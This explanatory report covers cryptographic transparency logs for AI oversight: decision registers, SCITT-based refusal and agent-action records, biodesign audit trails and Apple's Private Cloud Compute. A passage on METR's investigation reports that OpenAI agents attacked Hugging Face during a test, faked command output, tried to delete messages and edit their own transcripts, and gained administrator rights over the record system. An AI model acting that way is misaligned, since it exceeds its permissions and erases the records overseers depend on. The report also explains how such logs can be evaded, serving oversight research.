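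Reilly requires the company to sign each disclosure and include the recipient's identity, so that leaks can be traced. The tracing works only if the recipient leaks the whole signed document. A recipient who passes on only the value, the salt and the hashes still gives the next reader enough to check the value against the register.

Records go into a register, which the company may run itself. Each entry contains the hash of the one before. The register's operator must publish a signed head, consisting of the latest entry's hash, the number of entries and the time, at least once a day and immediately after an incident or suspension. It sends each head to an outside timestamping service and an independent archive, and Reilly forbids software to report a record as verified if it can't complete the check against them. This rule makes the scheme stronger than Ojewale and colleagues' library,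 which treats outside anchoring as optional.

Reilly tells auditors to use compact proofs to check many records at once. Those proofs rely on a Merkle tree of entries, but he defines the head as the last hash in a chain, so this detail needs work. If the chain had only a few thousand small entries, auditors could read all of it instead. The company can publish every entry because the sensitive fields are hidden.

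### The completeness attestation

Reilly's partial remedy for omission is a signed statement, which he recommends at least every three months, in which the company says:

- which parts of the organisation the register covers;
- how it looks for unregistered systems;
- what period the search covered;
- which gaps it knows about;
- how many active systems the register contains, and as of which head;
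- which role stands behind the statement.

A company may admit in its attestation that it finds its AI systems only by asking staff to report them. Reilly accepts such an attestation but tells readers to treat it as weak evidence. It doesn't help anyone find unregistered systems, but if somebody does find one, the company has breached a specific claim it signed.

He suggests comparing the register with independent traces, such as payments to AI vendors or network traffic. For a frontier developer, the closest equivalent is what Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power to reveal undisclosed training runs. A large run with no approval in the decision log would stand out. They concede that compute accounting is hard to do well. Public releases are easier to check, because anyone can list the models a company sells and look for a decision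 to release each one.

### One release in six entries

A developer could use Reilly's format to record its safety decisions, because software that follows his rules accepts unfamiliar fields in a system record. The developer would add fields for the threshold, the verdict, the permitted next step, any required safeguard, and the reasons for and against.

| Entry | Date | Event type in the draft | What the developer records |
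|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 February | Registration | A model reaches the threshold if it solves 15 or more of 40 hacking tasks; if so, the company may release it only with a filter that blocks hacking requests |
| 2 | 16 March | Evaluation | The unfinished model solved 11 of 40; hash of the test report |
| 3 | 18 March | Revision | Threshold reached: false; the head of safety approves further training, citing entry 2 |
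| 4 | 20 April | Evaluation | The finished model solved 17 of 40; hash of the test report |
| 5 | 22 April | Revision | Threshold reached: true; the head of safety approves release with the filter, citing entry 4, and notes a reviewer's objection that the filter is easy to evade |
| 6 | 4 May | Revision | Status changes from "evaluation" to "production"; hash of the released model, instructions and filter |

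The public can see the model's name, the dates, the types of event, and the change to "production" on 4 May, but not the threshold, the scores, the verdicts or the reviewer's objection.

In June, an auditor asks to see the threshold and the second verdict. The company sends the values with their salts and hashes. She recomputes the commitments, uses the hashes to compute each record's root, compares the roots with the records in the register, and checks that the register's published heads include those records. She now knows that the company set the threshold six weeks before the first test and gave its verdict 12 days before launch. She can also see that somebody objected to the filter and the company went ahead.

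The verdict is where the salt matters most. Suppose the developer had simply hashed the word "true" or "false". A competitor who wanted to know the verdict in entry 5 would need two hashes:

```
SHA-256("true")  = b5bea41b...
SHA-256("false") = fcbcf165...
```

The published value begins with b5bea41b, so the model reached the threshold. Adding the field's name to the hash wouldn't help, because the register publishes the names. With a secret 128-bit salt, the competitor would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each answer. Reilly warns in one passage that a field with few possible values stays guessable even after the company has destroyed the salt, but in another he writes that someone without the salt can't guess at all. The second statement is right if the salt is random and nobody else has a copy.

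Salts don't hide which fields a record contains. If the field for a required safeguard appeared only in entry 5, its presence would reveal the verdict. The developer should include the same fields in every entry and fill the unused ones with a blank value, much as Reilly advises for optional fields in general.

### What a later edit would reveal

In September, criminals use the model to attack a hospital, and investigators find that the company had switched the filter off in June. An executive wants it to look as if nobody had required the filter, so he changes the threshold in entry 1 from 15 to 20 and the verdict in entry 5 to "false".

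Since the executive controls the company's keys, he can recompute and sign all six entries, and the new chain passes every internal check. But it no longer matches any of the heads that the timestamping service and the archive have stored since 3 February, which exposes the change. If he had altered only entry 5, the first mismatch would be in the head for 22 April. Daily heads therefore date the earliest altered entry to within a day.

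To find out what the register contained before a change, investigators need a saved copy of it, which contains the original commitment, and the original value and salt. The company can't make the original commitment match a different value, but it can claim to have lost the salt. Reilly's format has a procedure for destroying values and salts so that companies can comply with requests to erase personal data, though the company must add an entry recording the destruction. For safety decisions, the company should deposit the salts with an auditor when it makes each entry, and it should have no right to destroy them.

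An honest company that thought 15 was too low would add a new entry that raised the threshold and cited entry 1. Readers with access would see that the change came after a score of 17. The company would have to give a reason, and it might have a good one, such as evidence that some tasks were trivial.

### An intact record can be false

If the testing team knew in March that better instructions raised the score from 11 to 25 and left that result out, Entry 2 would still pass every check. This is the most serious objection to logs of safety decisions, and cryptographers raise it themselves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), discusses the claim that blockchains can distinguish AI-generated content from human work. According to the survey, a blockchain provides "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth", so if a detector mislabels a picture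 and somebody records the label, the blockchain preserves the error permanently.

Allen and colleagues made this point about content labels, but it also applies to a verdict about a threshold, which people also reach outside the log. They describe someone who displays an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photographs it with a camera that signs its images. The photograph carries a genuine signature but gives a false impression. A developer could similarly log a genuine hash of a genuine report on a test that was too easy to pass.

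More records of the same sort don't solve this. A list of training data doesn't prove that the company used that data, and even a true list wouldn't settle how the model behaves, because that also depends on the training procedure. Allen and colleagues add that randomness in training usually makes it infeasible to repeat a run and compare the weights, and that there is no generally effective method for finding a backdoor planted in a model. A recorded hash does identify which model the company tested, so an outsider could test the same one again if the company kept a copy and allowed it.

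Reilly concedes that a register can't catch a determined liar, but says it makes the lie "fixed in time and attributable". The value of this depends on the truth coming out some other way, through a whistleblower, a court or an independent retest. The company then can't claim that it had reported 25 all along, or that it hadn't yet tested the model. Lying would also require an early commitment, because the testing team would have to settle on 11 in March, before anyone knew which facts would later matter, and keep every later entry consistent with it.

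The reply is weaker for vague entries, since no later discovery can contradict "we judged the risk acceptable". The record is also "attributable" only in a limited sense, because the company signs it and it names a role, not a person. To hold a person responsible, investigators would need a separate record of who was head of safety on 22 April.

A permanent record might also make companies less candid. Lawyers who know that a court could order the salts disclosed may advise staff to write as little as possible. Redwood raises a similar worry, that more transparency could lead a company to avoid looking into risks. Hidden fields reduce the incentive to hold back, because rivals and journalists can't read them. A fixed list of required fields also helps, since an auditor would notice a blank next to "strongest evidence against."

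Reilly expects the most common failure will be people mistaking a verified register for proof of a well-run system. He asks software makers not to display words such as "safe", "approved" or "compliant" next to a successful check.

### When the company supplies the logs

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into several of these problems in August 2026 when it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI asked for the analysis and restricted its dates, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises without direct access to the relevant data on its infrastructure.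 They could ask for records, but OpenAI decided what to hand over.

They mainly received the messages that the agents had left for one another on a shared server and transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI said it hadn't redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had.

Completeness was harder to establish, but METR tested part of it. It drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. METR could trace only three of those to an agent in the roughly 285 transcripts that OpenAI had first selected, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then ran a larger version of the test and estimated that the set held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample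 of 100 messages, METR found the specific actions that wrote 93 and judged that agents in the collection had also written six of the other seven. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of activity on the message board.

The test worked because two systems had recorded the same events. An auditor could check a decision log the same way, by drawing a random sample of launches and training runs from the company's computer records and looking in the log for the approval of each one. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, however, so METR couldn't check them against anything held outside the company. The test also couldn't reveal agents that had never posted on that server, and METR found signs that a small minority of the communication had taken place elsewhere.

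The agents were themselves a threat to the records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, they had faked the output of some commands, which METR judged to be small experiments. They also tried to delete messages and edit their transcripts. METR found no successful attempt but couldn't rule one out, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. An append-only log of everything written to that server, with a daily hash held outside OpenAI, would have let METR check whether anyone had removed older entries. Developers now have to keep such logs out of reach of their models as well as their staff.

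The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so METR couldn't question it, and a recorded hash would have been little use for a retest.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, which it relied on heavily to read the transcripts. It also discloses that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting choices, though it stands by its findings.

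None of the seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on concerns who at OpenAI approved the test or what that person knew. They also left the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards out of scope. METR wants future inquiries to also ask whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That work could take weeks or months, and a dated record of who had approved each run and what the tests had shown by then would make it easier.

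### Scores and status

| Feature | AAL-2 audit | AAL-4 audit | Reilly's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | No | Yes, for the auditors | Yes, for anyone with an earlier head and the entries since |
| Public reading | No, only a summary or redacted report | No, only a summary or redacted report | Partly: public fields, with the rest committed |
| Operators independent of the party being recorded | No, the company keeps the logs | Not specified, though several independent teams check them | Optional for the register; required for the archive |
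| A receipt on submission | No | Not described | Partly: the operator signs every entry |
| Someone who refuses what is not logged | No, though buyers and insurers could demand an audit | No, though a government or treaty could require it | No |
| Monitors with a reason to look | Partly: auditors, whom the company may be paying | Yes: several audit teams paid by somebody else, and whistleblowers offered bounties | Partly: customers, auditors and regulators |
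| A narrow standard record | No | Partly: logs, with no common format given | Partly: common fields, but none for a release decision |
| Status | Idea | Idea | Individual draft |

AAL-1 audits are a little further along, since a few developers have already allowed assessments at roughly that level. Developers do this voluntarily and can stop whenever they like.

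## Log formats for refusals, agent actions and biological designs

An auditor who visits three AI developers may need different software to check each one's decision log, because the logs may be in different formats. Reilly's format wouldn't fully solve this, because it has its own kind of register and its own proofs. In June 2026 the IETF published a more general standard, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an architecture for transparency logs that can hold any kind of signed statement. Several drafts now build on it for AI, each with a different kind of record.

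### Certificate Transparency for any signed statement

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) was written with software in mind. A company that buys a program may receive a list of its components, a malware scan and a release approval, and later a warning about a security flaw. Different organisations write these statements in different formats, and a supplier can quietly withdraw one that has become embarrassing. The paper's architecture, SCITT, standardises how issuers sign their statements and what a log must do with them, but not what the statements contain.

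Birkholz and colleagues describe SCITT as a generalisation of CT, and each role has a counterpart there.

| Role in SCITT | What it does | Counterpart in CT | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Signs a statement about a product | CA | Can be anyone the service accepts, including an outside tester |
| Transparency service | Checks statements, records them and sends receipts | Log | May keep only a hash of each statement |
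| Registration policy | Sets the conditions for recording a statement | The log's list of accepted CAs | The service must enter the policy in its own log |
| Receipt | Proves that the statement is in the log | Signed certificate timestamp | Contains an inclusion proof, not a promise |
| Verifier (the standard's "relying party") | Checks the receipt before using the product | Browser | Sets its own rules, and one receipt can be enough |
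| Auditor | Replays the log and looks for errors | Monitor | May be unable to read encrypted statements |

Suppose a testing firm finds that a model solves 17 of 40 hacking tasks. The firm signs a statement containing that result, its own name and a subject, such as the model's hash. The log service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. The developer sends the statement and receipt to a bank that is considering the model. The bank can check both offline if it has the public keys of the testing firm and the service.

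The receipt improves on CT's original design, in which a log returns only a promise to record a certificate. A SCITT service must record the statement before it releases the receipt, and the receipt includes the proof, so the bank can check the proof without telling the service which model it is considering. The standard's sample receipt is for the last entry in an eight-entry log and contains three hashes, which would be h7, h56 and h1234 in the tree drawn earlier.

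An inclusion proof doesn't rule out a split view, because a dishonest service could sign two different trees. Birkholz and colleagues forbid split views but don't specify how to prevent them, mentioning trusted hardware and agreement between several machines as possibilities. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, while consistency proofs are optional. Anyone who adopts SCITT for AI records should require both kinds of proof.

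Receipts also go out of date. If the testing firm tries better instructions and the model solves 25 tasks, the standard recommends registering a new statement under the same subject. Anyone who searches the log for that subject will find both statements. But the bank's old receipt still verifies, so if the bank only checks offline, it will never learn about the second result.

One provision lets a service return its log to an earlier state and issue new receipts if somebody steals the key it uses to sign receipts. This fits awkwardly with an append-only log, because an auditor who saved a later root could not tell the rollback from a dishonest deletion. The service would therefore have to announce the change and account for every entry it dropped.

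Issuers can also register only the statements that suit them. Birkholz and colleagues say verifiers should not accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. Chrome applies this rule to certificates, but under SCITT each verifier decides whether to follow it. SCITT therefore constrains issuers less than CT constrains CAs, even though, of the two, only SCITT is on the IETF's standards track.

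### Attempts and outcomes

SCITT leaves others to define what an AI company should record. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) does so for requests that an AI system refuses. Tokachi Kamimura, of the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, wrote the draft in response to an incident in January 2026. By Kamimura's account, the AI system Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed its moderation was working. Outsiders had no way to check whether the system had refused anything.

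The draft defines four kinds of record. Each one has an identifier, a time and the name of the AI system.

| Record | When the system creates it | What else it must contain | What it may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | When a request arrives, before any safety check | A hash of the prompt and the type of input | The model, the content policy, a pseudonym for the user |
| DENY | When it refuses | The identifier of the attempt | The type of risk, a risk score, the reason, whether a person was involved |
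| GENERATE | When it produces the content | The identifier of the attempt | A hash of the output |
| ERROR | When it fails for a technical reason | The identifier of the attempt | An error code and message |

If a company recorded requests only after its safety filter had judged them, it could leave out the ones that the filter handled badly. Under Kamimura's rules, the company registers each request before the filter judges it, so dropping a request afterwards leaves an attempt without an outcome.

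The central rule is that every registered attempt must have exactly one outcome, which can be a DENY, a GENERATE or an ERROR. The number of attempts must therefore equal the number of outcomes. An auditor also has to match the identifiers, because the totals would still be equal if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none.

Suppose an image service registers 1,000 attempts in a day. It generates 900 images, refuses 85 requests and fails on 15. The outcomes add up to 1,000, and the log has 2,000 entries. The table shows what auditors would see if records went missing.

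| What went wrong | Attempts | Generated | Refused | Errors | Does the count reveal it? | Do the log's proofs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 900 | 85 | 15 | | |
| Five refusals are missing | 1,000 | 900 | 80 | 15 | Yes, there are only 995 outcomes | Only if the log had already recorded them |
| Five refusals are missing, along with their attempts | 995 | 900 | 80 | 15 | No | Only if the log had already recorded them |
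| The service never logged 50 further images | 1,000 | 900 | 85 | 15 | No | No |

If only the five refusals are missing, an auditor can list the five attempts that have no outcome and ask about each. Some may be requests still waiting for human review. This check works whether the company deleted the refusals or never submitted them.

The count doesn't reveal the removal if the company also removes the five matching attempts, because 900, 80 and 15 add up to the remaining 995. A company might do this if the five requests came from somebody who later committed the crime he had asked about, since the refusals would show that the company had been warned. Kamimura points out this weakness and says that detecting such a removal requires a commitment to the whole set of records, such as the log's root. An auditor who saved the root of the 2,000-entry log can ask for a consistency proof between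 it and the current root, and no valid proof exists if the ten entries are gone.

But the checks can catch a deletion only after the ten records have reached the log. Kamimura suggests that companies making voluntary disclosures could keep records locally and register them daily. If the company refused the five requests at nine in the morning and heard about the crime at four, it could delete all ten records before that evening's registration, and every check would pass. For high-assurance uses, Kamimura suggests registration within seconds. Consecutive numbers would also help, because a missing pair would leave a visible gap, but the draft recommends identifiers that sort by time and don't run in sequence.

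The 50 unlogged images are the worst case. The service handled 1,050 requests and produced 950 images, yet the logged count balances and every proof verifies. Kamimura acknowledges that the format can't detect a system that bypasses logging, and that secure hardware wouldn't by itself show that a company had logged every request. The evidence would have to come from outside the log. An investigator who obtained one of the images could hash it and look for a matching GENERATE record, but the field for the image's hash is optional, and the hash changes if anyone resizes or recompresses the picture.

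### What the refusal records leave out

A company could also generate an image and record a refusal, so the entries prove only that it claimed to have refused 85 requests. They also don't show whether it should have refused any of the 900 it granted. Kamimura forbids storing the original prompts, to keep the log from becoming a collection of harmful material, so regulators would see only hashes and couldn't judge the decisions. In the Grok case, regulators could have learned from an honest log how often the system refused, but they would have had to test the system themselves to find out what it let through.

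The draft doesn't require a salt for the prompt hashes, so anyone who can read an entry can test guesses about the prompt. Kamimura recognises this risk and suggests access controls, rate limits and short retention. For example, the prompt hash in the draft's sample ATTEMPT record, which starts with 7f83b165, is the hash of "Hello World!". If each record had its own salt, an auditor with copies of the salts could still check whether a particular prompt was among the 1,000 attempts by computing 1,000 hashes.

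Kamimura knows of no implementation outside VeritasChain. VeritasChain has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft's record definitions, and no regulator, court or auditor has accepted evidence in this format. The current version, number 04 of 24 October 2026, replaces the previous version's claim that recording attempts first "prevents" selective logging with the weaker claim that doing so makes some of it detectable.

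### Agents that pay and sign

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) requires a record of each "material action" an AI agent takes. The term covers actions that move money, change a contract, use regulated data, make an important decision about a person, or commit an outside system to something hard to undo. Each record contains hashes of the agent's input, its output and each tool call, along with the agent's version, the responsible organisation and the time.

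That organisation signs the record and sends it to an independent "evidence custodian", which acts as the transparency service and must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Emirdag says the guarantees are void if one organisation fills both roles. Neither SCITT nor Kamimura's draft requires the roles to be separate.

Each agent has its own numbered hash chain:

```
content hash = SHA-256(record)
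chain hash   = SHA-256(content hash + previous chain hash
                       + time + agent identifier)
```

The custodian must reject a record if its number or previous hash doesn't follow from the last record, or if the organisation captured it more than 300 seconds before submitting it. Suppose an agent makes three payments, and the organisation numbers the records 41, 42 and 43. If it withholds 42, the custodian rejects 43. But if the organisation never creates a record of the second payment, the third becomes number 42 and there is no gap. The numbering can therefore reveal suppression only of records that already have a number, which limits Emirdag's argument that a gap would be evidence of suppression even if an attacker controlled the software that captures the actions.

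Payments are still easier to check than refusals, because someone else usually has a record of them. A supplier could compare the payments it received with the agent's chain and notice any that were missing. The format has a field for outside references such as payment numbers. Emirdag expects business partners, insurers and regulators to check the records, but they would need permission because the draft restricts access to the chain.

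Emirdag says that a receipt for a position in the chain gives the same structural guarantee as an inclusion proof in a Merkle tree, though the receipt takes more work to check, as with any hash chain. The design solves a problem with the log by Ojewale and colleagues, where showing part of the chain meant handing over everything around it. Its links depend only on short headers, so the custodian can show those and keep the contents private. The headers still reveal when the agent acted and how often.

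The format handles private details less well. When the organisation removes a value such as an account number, the record keeps a hash of the original, and the format has no field for a salt. Anyone with the record could find an eight-digit account number by hashing all 100 million possibilities, which takes a laptop less than a minute.

If the organisation and the custodian collude, they can invent or suppress records, which Emirdag regards as an unavoidable limit of evidence that depends on two parties. CT reduces the same risk by requiring receipts from two operators, and an agent's owner could likewise send each record to two custodians.

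The draft is a first version from April 2026 and expires on 15 October 2026. It takes its record format from a specification by the company VERIDIC, which includes a reference implementation of the checks. Emirdag names no organisation that uses it.

*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that does use a Merkle tree. It packs the evidence from each agent run into a "capsule" and records the capsule's seal in a log modelled on CT. Anyone who kept an earlier checkpoint can prove that a logged capsule was later removed or replaced. This guarantee does not cover a run whose capsule never entered the log, as with Emirdag's unnumbered payment.

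### Published attacks on a company's own system

Companies that sell software for controlling AI agents claim that it blocks forbidden actions. Their customers' logs can't confirm this, because they record the actions that happened, not the ones the software blocked. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes that a company run a public set of attacks against its own system and publish a signed report of each run, called a refusal digest.

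One test tries to pass an amendment illegally. If the attempt succeeded, the system would record an "AmendmentRatified" event. The digest describes the attack and the guard that should stop it, and includes the exact error message and the complete event log of the attempt. Each test runs on a fresh copy of the system, so earlier tests can't affect the log. A verifier checks the signatures and confirms that the log contains no "AmendmentRatified" event.

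If the guard fails, the company must publish the result as an "unexpected pass". The digest is still valid because it accurately records the failure. Customers therefore have to check the number of refusals as well as the signature, a step that hurried buyers could easily miss.

A dishonest company could run the tests once and republish the same event log for years. To prevent this, each digest includes a 32-byte value called a seed, and a fixed formula derives the event log's identifiers from it. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and an old log won't match a new seed. But the company chooses the seed, and it could run an older, safer version of its software with a fresh one, because the digest doesn't record which version the company tested. Sabey acknowledges this and suggests adding a build attestation later, similar to those in attested evaluations.

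Sabey also recommends calculating each seed from the hash of the previous digest, so that the runs form a sequence. A company can still hide a failure. If run 7 fails, it can fix the fault, repeat the tests with the same seed and publish only the clean result. An outsider who ran the tests could prevent that. For now companies vouch for their own runs, but Sabey plans for independent testers to countersign digests in future versions. Sabey also advises companies that publish regularly to register each digest with a service such as SCITT, so that they can't backdate a clean one after an incident.

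Jaryn Sabey, of Continuity Laboratories, says the format comes from a production system that runs these tests on a regular schedule. The project has published sample digests, some forged, so that programmers can check whether their verifiers reject the forgeries. Version 02 of the draft is dated 21 July 2026 and expires on 22 January 2027.

### Records of biological designs

AI tools can now propose new proteins and other biological material. Researchers often send the sequences for these designs to companies that synthesise DNA to order. *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that current screening depends on comparing orders with known sequences. That comparison is less useful when a tool can design something that resembles none of them. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in the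 RAND paper *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, start from the same difficulty, that a synthesis company can't easily tell whether the person who ordered a sequence designed it for a safe purpose.

Others had suggested keeping records for this reason. The Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024) reports that they wanted companies to screen and log all synthesised DNA, with records that investigators could decrypt if a new biological threat appeared. Later that year, NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) explored pilot projects in which design tools would sign information about the design process, which developers could share with synthesis companies. In August 2025, NTI released its metadata exchange, developed with the software company Lattice Automation, along with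 open-source software.

The 2026 RAND proposal combines hash chaining, signing with hardware-bound keys, and an append-only transparency log to create a tamper-evident audit trail that works across different design tools. Suppose a researcher asks a tool for an enzyme that breaks down plastic. In outline, the tool would record her request, the candidates it produced and the one she chose. The hash chain would link these steps, so she couldn't swap one without breaking the links that follow. The hardware-bound key would tie the records to a particular machine, and the log would establish their date. When she ordered the sequence, the synthesis company could check that it matched the one in the trail.

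The synthesis company could act like a browser in CT, because it sees the order and can refuse it. But a missing record would be harder to interpret than a missing certificate receipt, because researchers also order sequences they copied from a public database or edited by hand. A company that rejected every order without a design trail would turn away many ordinary research orders. An attacker could also use an unlogged tool and claim to have used none, or enter a false, harmless purpose into a logged tool, and the trail would record it.

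Berke and colleagues consider the technical components mature and proven in adjacent fields. They regard three other obstacles as more consequential:

- No governance structures exist to operate the shared infrastructure.
- An audit requirement would burden some researchers more than others.
- Institutions have limited capacity to review the records and act on them.

Certificate Transparency faced milder versions of these problems, because browser makers could decide which logs to trust and most of the work fell on commercial certificate authorities. Biological design has no equivalent of the browser makers. A university laboratory that runs free software on shared computers would probably find hardware-bound signing harder to arrange than a drug company. Reviewers also need expertise and time to judge whether a protein in a design trail is dangerous.

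The first obstacle already affects *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens biological designs made with AI agents and keeps a hash-chained log. As with Ojewale and colleagues' library, whoever controls the log can rewrite it undetected unless an outsider holds an earlier hash. The software has a hook for publishing hashes to a second party, but the project doesn't run a store for them, so users would need to find an organisation willing to keep them.

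Berke and colleagues therefore advise biosecurity policymakers to commission a governance design before anyone invests more in the technology. They want groups of synthesis companies to try submitting audit trails voluntarily, and regulators to assess how the scheme would affect the rules on dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm. They also advise developers of design tools to study the specification early and identify what would be hard to build in.

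Putting governance first makes sense, because the hash chain and the log will be of little use until somebody runs them and reads the entries. The voluntary trial could measure how long a review takes and how often harmless designs look suspicious, which would help in deciding whether a requirement is worth the burden. It will probably attract mostly honest customers, so it can't show whether the scheme would catch an attacker.

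RAND (2026) announced a broader biosecurity strategy in August, with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. It concludes that no company, agency or nation can build the shared infrastructure needed to detect such attacks alone, and that several of the measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Design trails have the same weakness if a customer whose order is refused by one company can place it with another in a country outside the scheme.

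### Scores and status

| Feature | SCITT | Kamimura | Emirdag | Sabey | Berke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable append-only history | Yes, though consistency proofs are optional | Yes, for records that reach a SCITT service | Yes, for anyone with an earlier receipt and the links since | Only if the company registers its digests | Planned |
| Public reading | Partly: the operator can restrict access | No, access controls advised | No, by permission only | Yes, for digests the company publishes | Open, pending the governance design |
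| Operators independent of the party being recorded | Optional | Optional | Yes, required | No | Open: no body exists to run the log |
| A receipt on submission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the company registers its digests | Likely, since transparency logs normally issue them |
| Someone who refuses what is not logged | Partly: advice to verifiers | No | No: the custodian can reject a record but not stop an action | No | Partly: synthesis companies could, but the first step is voluntary |
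| Monitors with a reason to look | Depends on the use | Partly: auditors and regulators, who see only hashes | Partly: business partners and insurers with access | Partly: customers | Partly: synthesis companies and regulators, with limited capacity |
| A narrow standard record | Partly: a fixed envelope with any contents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planned |
| Status | Adopted standard | Individual draft | Individual draft | Individual draft | Idea |

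Kamimura, Emirdag and Sabey each submitted their work to the IETF as individuals, and the IETF has endorsed none of it. Kamimura's and Emirdag's drafts rely on SCITT, which the IETF has approved. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its refusal log uses an IETF standard, although the IETF has approved only the signed envelope and the log. A buyer should ask which document defines the records and who operates the transparency service.

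## Where AI companies already use transparency logs

Several companies already use transparency logs for their AI products. The logs hold hashes of server software or signatures on model files, which are easier to standardise than refusals or safety verdicts. Apple's system is the closest to Certificate Transparency (CT), because the user's phone rejects any server whose software isn't in the log.

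### How an iPhone chooses a server

Apple's devices run small AI models locally and send harder requests to the cloud. A server has to read a request to answer it, so Apple can't protect these requests with the end-to-end encryption used for private messages. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the system of that name (PCC), explains why promises about ordinary cloud services are hard to check. A software update might accidentally start recording private data, and outside researchers would have no way to notice.

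PCC deals with this in five steps:

1. Apple finishes a release of its server software, hashes the code and adds the hashes, which it calls measurements, to an append-only log.
2. When a server starts, its hardware lets only code that Apple has signed run. The server then produces an attestation that links the hashes of that code to the server's public key.
3. When the user asks for something the phone can't handle, the phone receives a list of available servers and compares their attested hashes with the releases in the log.
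4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the matching servers can read it.
5. A server answers and deletes the user's data.

If an intruder installs software on one server to copy every prompt, the software's hash won't match any in the log, so phones won't give that server the key it needs to read their requests. This happens automatically, just as Chrome rejects a certificate that lacks receipts.

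Apple's own staff face the same check. To run the copying software, they would have to add its hash to the log. Apple has promised to publish the software behind every hash, so a researcher might find the copying code.

### Apple keeps its own log

Certificate Transparency divides the work among certificate authorities, log operators and browser makers. In Private Cloud Compute, Apple writes the server software, controls the log and programs the phone that checks it. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), a trade report, Apple keeps control of the transparency mechanisms even when another company owns the servers.

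This leaves room for a split view. If a government ordered Apple to spy on one customer, Apple could add the spying software to a second copy of the log and show that copy only to the customer's phone, while researchers kept reading the first. Apple forbids the outside CT logs that its devices trust from doing this, but its posts on PCC don't name anyone who would enforce the same rule on Apple.

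Private Cloud Compute (PCC) makes it harder for Apple to single out a customer to deceive. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that a request is legitimate without identifying the user. But Apple also writes the phone's software and could change what the phone checks.

Witnesses would be a stronger defence. These are outside organisations that check that each new root extends the previous one, then sign it. Phones could reject any root without their signatures. In an October 2024 Hacker News thread, *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a commenter asked Apple to add witness signatures. Apple's June 2026 announcement, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, doesn't mention any.

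Anyone with a suitable Mac can read the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes free tools that list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the software and run it in a virtual machine. Apple has also published source code for some components, including the program on the user's device that refuses to send data to servers running unlogged software. Researchers can therefore study how this program works, although Apple's licence limits what they may do with the code.

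Apple logs a hash of each release and promises to publish the software within 90 days, or earlier if the related software update comes out first. It could therefore use a release for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it. By contrast, CT monitors can read a whole certificate within about a day.

Few of PCC's users could recognise a bad entry in its log the way site owners can in CT, so Apple pays experts to look for problems. In 2024 it offered up to $1 million for a way to run arbitrary code through a remote attack, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

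### Servers in Google's data centres

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that it would extend PCC to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Three days later, Google confirmed in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) that the two companies had built the platform together. The platform uses NVIDIA graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip.

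In its own data centres, Apple controls the hardware from the factory onwards. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, and several teams check the machine again on arrival while an outside observer watches. For Google's data centres, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every machine in the PCC fleet.

The ledger addresses a weakness in attestation, which depends on a secret key inside a chip. Someone who extracted one chip's key, or secretly installed a tampered machine in a data centre, might produce attestations that looked genuine. If Apple has fixed the list of accepted machines in advance, an extra machine should stand out. Apple's announcement doesn't explain who can read the ledger, or whether phones check it before they send a request.

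Apple also requires that attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised rest on hardware from at least two independent makers, much as Chrome requires receipts from two operators. The rule covers only hardware, and phones still accept only software that Apple has approved.

The Google Cloud version was incomplete when Apple announced it. Apple planned to add the remaining protections over the summer and to publish a fuller security guide later in the year. It also promised to publish the software and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, so they could test more than a simulation on a Mac.

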